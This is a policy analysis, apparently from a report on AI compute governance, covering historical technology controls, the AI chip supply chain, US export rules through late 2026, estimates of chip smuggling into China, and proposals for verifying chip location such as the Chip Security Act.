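The British television license and Pakistan's phone register worked fairly well on millions of cheap devices, so high prices can't explain their success. Scarce supply doesn't explain the different outcomes of banknote detection and Clipper either. But the successful rules on cheap devices mainly collected money, and owners who paid kept the full use of what they had bought. The record contains no example of a ban on something people badly want that even partly succeeded with cheap, widely owned devices. For such a ban to work, a high unit cost or a site too large to hide looks close to necessary. High cost isn't sufficient,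 because China's disc exports resumed while pressing lines were still expensive.

### How much 13 cases can prove

Seven features with three levels each allow 2,187 combinations, but the table has only 13 rows. Some features also always occur together, so more careful coding could not separate their effects. Both high-cost technologies had fewer than 10,000 units in use, and both technologies with high supplier dependence were highly detectable.

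The outcomes were known before anyone chose the cases or wrote the coding rules, which makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there. For example, the result for disc plants depends on the five-year limit for substitutes. With a one-year limit, the plants would have faced only "some" substitutes, because a burner still cost nearly $1,000 in 1995, and they would look less like an exception. A fairer test would have one person code the features without knowing the outcomes and another code the outcomes without knowing the features.

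The selection also depends on what people wrote down. Auditors, trade associations and newspapers usually describe controls that caused trouble. A limit that makers adopted quietly and nobody minded could leave little evidence, so the table may understate how often factory rules succeed.

The columns leave out political will, which may matter as much as any of them. In early 1996 China had a watch list of 34 disc plants but had closed only seven. According to the Los Angeles Times, five of the seven had American partners, and analysts suggested that these plants might have had the least local protection. They might also have been the worst offenders. A few months later, under threat of sanctions, the government put inspectors in every known plant, although the price of a pressing line hadn't changed.

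### Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares much broader technologies. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organization. He chose four technologies because influential people had already proposed their governance as a model for AI, and because they differed from one another. He codes them as follows:

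| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows roughly correspond to unit cost and to having something physical to regulate. Nuclear technology scores "yes" on both, and Vermeer counts its governance as mostly successful. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its arsenal up. Governments also protected nuclear secrets, but they relied mainly on monitoring things such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The nuclear case is probably the best evidence from outside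 information technology for the view that scarcity and cost matter most.

Encryption scores "no" on both, although Clipper was a physical chip, because the US government could control the chip but not the mathematics or the software. Vermeer judges that export controls on encryption very likely limited its global spread, but that the motivated users who worried officials most could still get it. The controls also caused security problems long after they ended, because some standards kept an option for weak, exportable encryption.

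Genetic engineering shows that physical assets alone don't make control succeed. In the early 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Laboratories everywhere respected the pause until scientists agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, despite Chinese regulations and public warnings from other scientists. Both kinds of work used physical materials that a state could regulate. Vermeer attributes the different outcomes largely to consensus. The researchers of the 1970s were a small group discussing laboratory safety, whereas human gene editing raised ethical disagreements among many more people, with more money at stake.

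Such consensus probably also helped banknote detection, since central banks, printer makers and nearly all customers opposed counterfeiting. But the effect of consensus is hard to separate from that of demand. The National Security Agency reached an understanding with academic cryptographers around 1979, when businesses had little use for encryption. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. Vermeer emphasizes that officials stopped consulting the private sector, but better consultation might not have saved the agreement when companies' needs changed so much.

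Vermeer's comparison has the same weakness as the table of 13 controls, and its cases are fewer and broader. It gives no cutoffs for "yes" and "no", and each column combines many separate policies. Vermeer draws only conditional conclusions. He thinks rules like those for nuclear technology could suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. He doubts that such rules would work if general-purpose computers are enough to make dangerous models.

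### Chokepoints in global networks

Both comparisons treat the supply of a technology as fixed, but a control can change it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study how states use economic networks to put pressure on one another. Their paper *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) explains how a control could change supply.

"Weaponized Interdependence" describes a network as a set of linked points, such as banks or internet companies. New members tend to connect to the points that already have the most links, because they can reach the most people there. A few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, and no single company can easily change this. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, and can limit or punish others' use of it, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

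A state that has the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, and could cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of information, but it had no institutions that could make American companies exclude other countries. In the disc trade, China likewise had no authority over the foreign firms that made most pressing lines.

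Farrell and Newman test their argument on finance and the internet, and only suggest that some manufacturing supply chains work the same way. However, a bank that loses access to SWIFT loses the service immediately, while a customer that can't buy any more machines still has the old ones. A manufacturing chokepoint therefore gives the target time to adjust, and more of it the longer the machines last.

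Substitutes are central to their account too. The oil market has so many buyers and sellers that no one can control it from a single point. Farrell told Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023) that the idea applies only when the target has no very good alternative. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, for example, Chinese buyers would buy it elsewhere at a higher price.

Farrell and Newman also argue that using a chokepoint encourages others to build around it. Countries stay in a network as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the risk of exclusion. Suppose that relying on foreign suppliers saves a country $10 billion a year compared with running its own alternative, and that losing access without an alternative would cost $100 billion. The alternative becomes worthwhile once the country puts the risk of exclusion above 10% a year. Each time a state uses a chokepoint, other countries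 are likely to raise their estimate of that risk, even if they weren't the target.

Farrell and Newman's main example from manufacturing is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2018 the United States initially decided to cut ZTE off from global supply chains, which appears to have made the Chinese government seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Russia looked into new payment systems after Western threats to exclude it from SWIFT. These responses were mostly plans when Farrell and Newman wrote, so they are better evidence that targets want alternatives than that targets can build them.

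Older cases show that some targets of controls can find or build alternatives. India introduced its Param 8600 supercomputer in 1992, after American conditions had restricted its use of an imported Cray. Indian engineers built the machine from commercially available processors, though, so they still depended on other suppliers. Vermeer also cites some evidence that American companies selling encryption software lost sales to foreign firms that didn't face the same export rules. Nobody seems to have made a similar effort to avoid banknote detection, probably because few customers would want a printer without it. Demand creates the incentive to build an alternative, and how long that takes depends on how hard the controlled product is to make.

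Farrell and Newman think allies could bring about change faster than rivals. West European countries control other important points in the same networks, or could credibly set up their own. They had gone along with American pressure because they gained more from the system than they lost, but they could stop if the United States used its position against their core interests.

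## Where AI chips are made

The Netherlands has more power over AI chips than any other West European country because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips depend on these machines. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. A government could try to control new chips at any of these points, but no government has direct authority over them all.

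### From design to server

A chip begins as a design that sets the position of every transistor. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and the foundry then etches away or adds material to match it. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and an EUV machine costs around $200 million. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of the H100's, so making a million of them takes about 17,000 wafers, plus more to make up for defects.

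To keep the processor from waiting for data, manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. Packaging joins the processor and the stacks into one unit. Other companies then assemble servers, typically with eight AI chips each, or racks that link 72.

| Step | Main firms | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and a few others | Nvidia, 80% to 90% of sales to other companies |
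| EUV lithography | ASML | ASML, 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, more than half |
| Packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | TSMC, most |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and many others | Foxconn, about 40% by its own estimate |

The shares are industry estimates from 2024 and 2025 and depend on how the market is defined. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing power is lower than its share of sales. The number of firms at each step is more certain. Packaging may be spreading to more firms. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of a company press release, lists Amkor and SPIL among six suppliers that will expand production for Nvidia.

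Every AI chip has to pass through all of these steps, so the step with the least capacity caps total output. If firms outside the rules could together fabricate two million processors a year but get memory for only 500,000, they could finish only 500,000 chips. A government can therefore limit supply by controlling a single step, if nobody outside its control can do that step well.

Nvidia doesn't publish a price list. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in March 2024 that its Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. A server with eight H200s, an improved version of the H100, cost around $300,000 in 2025. Analysts put a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about $3 million, or $42,000 per chip including the other equipment. The newer Vera Rubin racks probably cost more. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which means it charged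 about $4 for every $1 its products cost to make. Few companies could charge that much if their customers had a good alternative.

### American rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to send the fastest AI chips to China. As with computers in the 1990s, officials rated each chip on its hardware alone. The rating, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating was 4,992.

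A chip needed a license if it rated at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, with the same processor but a connection of only 400 gigabytes a second. The slower connection increased the time needed to train a large model across many chips, but it left the lawful supply of processors almost intact. China still accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023.

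A year later BIS dropped the connection test, so the A800 needed a license too. It also began to measure performance density, a chip's rating divided by its area, to keep buyers from evading the limit with many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which rated 2,368, just under a cutoff of 2,400 in the new rules and about 15% of the H200's rating. By the quarter that ended in January 2024, before the H20 sold in large numbers, China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had fallen to around 5%.

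The H20 was much better at running trained models than its rating suggested. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, and the H20's memory could deliver 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350.

According to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports as well in April 2025, then reversed itself three months later. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that April. In the next quarter it sold none to customers in China, and it had already taken a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. This tightening cut lawful supply much faster than the first one, because Nvidia had no slower chip ready that Chinese companies wanted. The reversal did little to restore sales, which came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025,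 after the Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the H20.

#### Chipmaking tools and memory

The October 2022 rules also restricted American equipment, parts and expert help for advanced chip factories in China. The Dutch government had never licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine there. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added limits on some less advanced equipment, and in December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory.

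Sales of older lithography machines to China grew at first. China accounted for a little over a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 because Chinese chipmakers were buying the machines they could still get, and some were probably stocking up before the next round of limits. An announced control on tools can therefore increase lawful supply for a year or two, and the machines keep working for many years afterward.

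#### The decision to sell H200s

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The H200 rates about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's rating.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Exporters still need a license, but officials now judge each application for these chips on its merits, where they had previously presumed that they would refuse. The policy covers chips that rate below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, so the government had started to count memory speed. Applicants must meet several conditions:

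- Shipments of a model to China and Macau can't exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's performance.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that forbidden users can't rent the chips remotely.

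Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips from Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Officials can inspect them there, which they could not do when chips went straight from Asia to the buyer.

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If the approved chips were all one model, its maker would have to ship about 1.76 million in the United States to stay within the 50% cap. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US military lists as Chinese military companies.

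Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement included Hong Kong.

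By then the Chinese government was limiting supply more than the American one. China let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In November Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from AI chips in China for the following quarter.

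#### The rules in December 2026

BIS tightened the rules again on November 19, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply any data center worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Computing power counts as significant at a combined rating of 12 million, or about 760 H200s.

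The November rule also requires licenses for sales to five countries where officials see a risk of diversion, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes doesn't include the January policy on H200s, so that policy seems to remain in force.

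| Sale or service | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s and similar or slower controlled chips, from the US to China | License, case by case |
| Faster chips to China | License, with refusal likely |
| Controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | License, with refusal likely |
| Controlled chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | License, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned |
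| Controlled chips for a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies | License |

It is too early to measure the November rule's effect on supply. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

### Four properties of compute

The best-known argument for controlling AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, compared compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. People can copy and share those easily, and one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Compute depends on physical machines, and the paper names four properties that make it easier to govern:

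- Detectability: large AI projects often need thousands of chips in a big data center that draws a lot of power.
- Excludability: a seller can keep a physical chip from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models.
- Quantifiability: people can easily measure, report and verify computing power.
- Supply chain concentration: a few firms dominate several key steps, and supply can't expand quickly.

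Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets the chips, and to enforce rules. The paper also warns that better algorithms and hardware could weaken such controls, that some dangerous models may need little compute, and that restrictions encourage buyers to evade them. It recommends exempting small-scale computing from the controls.

In late 2026, fabrication, lithography and memory are still concentrated. Design has become somewhat less concentrated as cloud companies develop their own chips, but they mostly use the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia.

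Chips are also easy to count at the factory. A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed, and a laboratory can check a sample's performance. Measuring a chip's usefulness with one number is harder. BIS has rated chips by processing speed combined with connection speed, then by processing speed and density. Since January, it has also rated them by memory speed when reviewing licenses for China. BIS made each change either to cover something the previous measure had missed or to reflect a new decision about which chips to allow.

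Chip sellers can only partly control who uses their chips. Nvidia can refuse to ship a chip to a company in Beijing, but that company can rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to close this gap in November (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Buyers can also resell chips to smugglers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume somebody can check who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it moves through a third country, but provide no means of doing either.

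Sastry and colleagues' point about detectability applies to data centers, so it helps little at the factory. A foundry is impossible to hide, but it can't always tell whose chip it is making. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip sold by Huawei, a Chinese company that American rules barred TSMC from supplying. Another company had apparently placed the order. In January 2025 BIS responded by telling foundries to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted data center chip unless good evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome that presumption. Foundries therefore have to act as what Kraakman calls bouncers, screening customers who have good reason to disguise themselves.

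### How strong the chokepoint is

No earlier technology in the record combined such a concentrated supply with such expensive products. Disc plants were expensive but numerous, Clipper's buyers had free substitutes, and the export limits of the 1990s left ordinary processors on open sale. The AI rules cover processors, memory, factory equipment and, since November, large numbers of processors that Chinese companies rent.

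New AI chips also quickly outnumber old ones. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026. If the number of chips in use doubled each year and owners retired 10% of the old ones, a rule on new chips would cover 55% of the stock after one year and 80% after two. Revenue may have grown faster than the number of chips, but even if the number grew only half as fast, the rule would cover most of the stock within two years, although the old chips would still work.

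Obeying the rules costs Nvidia less than it used to. It expected revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after October 2026 without any AI chip sales to China. When other customers are waiting for every chip that TSMC can make, a refused Chinese order mostly just delays the sale of those chips. Nvidia still applied to sell AI chips in China, and it may care more about that market if demand elsewhere slows.

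#### Several governments and their interests

The main objection is that most of the companies at this chokepoint aren't American. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because the factories use American technology and equipment. This works as long as the foreign companies and their governments cooperate. ASML earned more than €10 billion from China in 2024, and South Korean memory makers have factories there. Farrell and Newman's warning about allies applies here because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do far more than China to build a supply chain free of American control.

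A single reluctant ally could not break the control alone, however, because the steps depend on one another. If the Netherlands began selling EUV machines to China, Chinese factories would still need years to learn to use them, and would still need high-bandwidth memory. Several governments would have to change course, or China would have to master several steps itself.

The American government has been less consistent than its allies. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it stopped sales of the H20, allowed them, approved the much faster H200, and then tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. BIS issued the November rule and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The American controls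 have depended on political will, as China's action against its disc plants did.

The chokepoint may also not last. Ansari argues that the period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to build controls into the hardware is getting shorter. The paper cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into enough of the chips in use. If work began in late 2026, enough chips would have the controls between 2032 and 2034. A license rule requires neither step, which is a strong reason to prefer it while manufacturing remains concentrated.

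### Makers and unit cost

AI chips have "few" makers by the criteria of the earlier comparison. One company supplies the EUV machines, three can fabricate the most advanced processors, and three make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A rule on server assemblers would have to cover dozens of firms, which is one reason the American rules concentrate on the earlier steps.

The score for unit cost depends on what a state wants to prevent. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and 10,000 of them at $35,000 each would cost $350 million, not counting buildings and power. The 760 or so H200s that count as significant computing power under the November rule would cost about $23 million at $30,000 each. Even one eight-chip server costs more than the $100,000 needed for a "high" score. A single chip, which can run many smaller models and fits in a suitcase, scores only "medium".

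## AI chips already sold

Export rules cover AI chips at the moment of sale, but a chip can keep running for years afterward. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers, which makes it easier to find. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that there could still be enough chips outside these data centers for a large training run that nobody monitors.

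### Who has the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold through the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as 15 million H100s. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned more than half of that capacity. If capacity has since grown 2.5-fold in a year, the total is now approaching 40 million H100 equivalents. The figures use this unit because the stock mixes old and new processors, including ones that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. No public register lists the chips or their owners, but a government could learn a lot by questioning a few dozen companies.

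That approach would not work for consumer graphics cards. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of these a year through shops and computer makers, which rarely keep track of the buyers. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched at $2,000 in 2025 and can run smaller AI models at home. A computer with one of these cards draws less than a kilowatt, about as much as a toaster. A register of graphics cards would have the same problems as the citizens' band register, and unlike citizens' band radios, the cards don't give off a radio signal that inspectors could trace.

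### How much power they draw

A cluster's electricity use can be worked out from the power ratings of its equipment. The Vera Rubin figure below is based on early reports, and the last column adds 20% for cooling and electrical losses.

| Equipment | Power per unit | 10,000 chips | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 10.2 kW | 13 MW | 15 MW |
| Blackwell rack, 72 chips | about 130 kW | 18 MW | 22 MW |
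| Vera Rubin rack, 72 chips | about 200 kW | 28 MW | 33 MW |

The Blackwell cluster uses as much electricity as about 80,000 Chinese households, and the Vera Rubin cluster uses about as much as the farm of 10,000 bitcoin-mining machines described earlier. Like the mining farm, a site that size is easy to find from its power contract, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

Smaller clusters are much less conspicuous. Under the November 2026 rule, about 760 H200s count as significant computing power. They would fill 95 servers and draw about 1.2 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as a hospital. One eight-chip server draws as much power as three mining machines.

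### Smuggling to China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $13.5 billion. The American government had approved about twice that many chips for lawful sale to China by May 2026. If the smuggled chips were about as powerful as H100s, they made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

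The true number of smuggled chips could be very different. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner that indictments and press investigations had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, whose combined total is a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the full total, which depends heavily on the share of smuggling that goes undetected. For example, if known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and a million with 90% undetected. CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000.

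Electricity statistics can't settle the question, because even 450,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts with cooling, well under 0.1% of the electricity China uses.

Court cases give a better idea of how smugglers work. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that the conspirators had set out dummy servers to fool inspectors.

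*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes for chips into China. These included purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and an importer that had bought $4.6 billion of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites press reports of a vendor arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million in Shenzhen, and of an Indian pharmaceutical company that passed more than 8,000 chips to Russia in six months.

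#### Why resale makes it easy

Nvidia often doesn't sell its chips directly to the companies that use them. As Feldgoise explains, a chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. If four sellers each have a 95% chance of screening their buyer properly, there is an 81% chance that all four do. A smuggler can also look for the least careful seller, as one would expect from Kraakman's third condition for gatekeepers.

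Most of these chips are also made outside the United States, so American agents have few chances to intercept them. Agents have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but this method depends on someone already suspecting the shipment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

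### Finding a chip by signal delay

One way to find diverted chips is to measure how long they take to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and uses the elapsed time to calculate the farthest the chip could be from the server.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply t milliseconds later, the chip is at most 100t kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. Even if the signal had traveled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers, and the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. An owner can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the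 signal arrive sooner. Using several servers narrows the area further.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think tank paper, rates this approach as the most promising because it is harder to fake than satellite positioning. But it is less precise. CSET estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data center from another nearby. The approach also can't show who is using a chip, so it doesn't help against a forbidden customer who rents chips in a permitted country.

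Someone who extracts the secret key from a chip could also defeat the location check by loading the key into a decoy in Singapore, which would respond promptly while the real chip runs in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

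A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. If the server gets no reply, the chip may be in China, or it may have broken. If a million exported chips are subject to checks and 2% fail in a normal year, 20,000 chips will stop responding that year because they broke, and somebody will have to find out which of the unresponsive chips were smuggled.

#### CSET's comparison with inspections

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal delay with the alternatives in CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*. They considered five categories of methods:

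- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, guessing a location from the networks a chip connects to, and signal delay

Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

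The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that qualified, inspections and signal delay. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario.

A simple example shows how evasion could reverse that result. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 foreign sites have diverted their chips, and that an inspection costs $10,000 and always detects any diversion at the site. Random inspections would then cost about $200,000 for each diversion they find. A delay system that costs $10 million a year would cost less per diversion if it caught more than 50 of the 100, but not if most of the guilty owners learned to fool it. The result therefore depends on the ranges of costs and evasion that CSET tested, though none of its scenarios favored inspections.

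Feldgoise still thinks inspections are needed, especially to follow up on suspicious results. A chip's failure to reply gives investigators a lead, but they may have to visit the site to prove anything. Inspectors would know where to look, unlike inspectors in the 1990s, who had to visit every listed computer. Feldgoise also expects the checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but calls the size of that effect unknowable.

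### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered chips in the two main export categories for advanced AI hardware. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

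The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman reads the bill as having the department decide which of these to require, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises it for leaving the choice to companies.

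The choice matters because some options are much weaker than others. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the bill could be satisfied by inventory monitoring, which CSET considered insecure. Rehman objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can prepare for it, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support that objection.

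The House text also seems to leave out most chips already in use, because it applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A chip that stays in a Malaysian data center would apparently need no mechanism until it changed hands.

#### Status in December 2026

The bill's supporters want to attach it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3, Faisal reports. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for the measures. By December 4 Congress had not released or passed the final text.

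The bill has support from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged." The conservative Heritage Foundation also supports the bill, as does GeoComply, a company that sells location technology and would presumably gain customers. In February 2026, GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) listed 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. Support for limits on chip sales grew further in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson then described a growing consensus, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

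Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. The estimate dates from before or around the time of Scott's approval, so the odds may now be better. A Brookings Institution scholar told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending.

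#### Objections from industry and from China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

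Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses signal delay and server data to judge where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe. But customers who install the software are cooperating, and tracking their chips is much easier than tracking those of an owner who wants to deceive Nvidia. The association could therefore still be right about smugglers.

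Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, which better engineering would not fix. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but a weaker one against the bill, since the November rule on remote access deals with rented chips separately.

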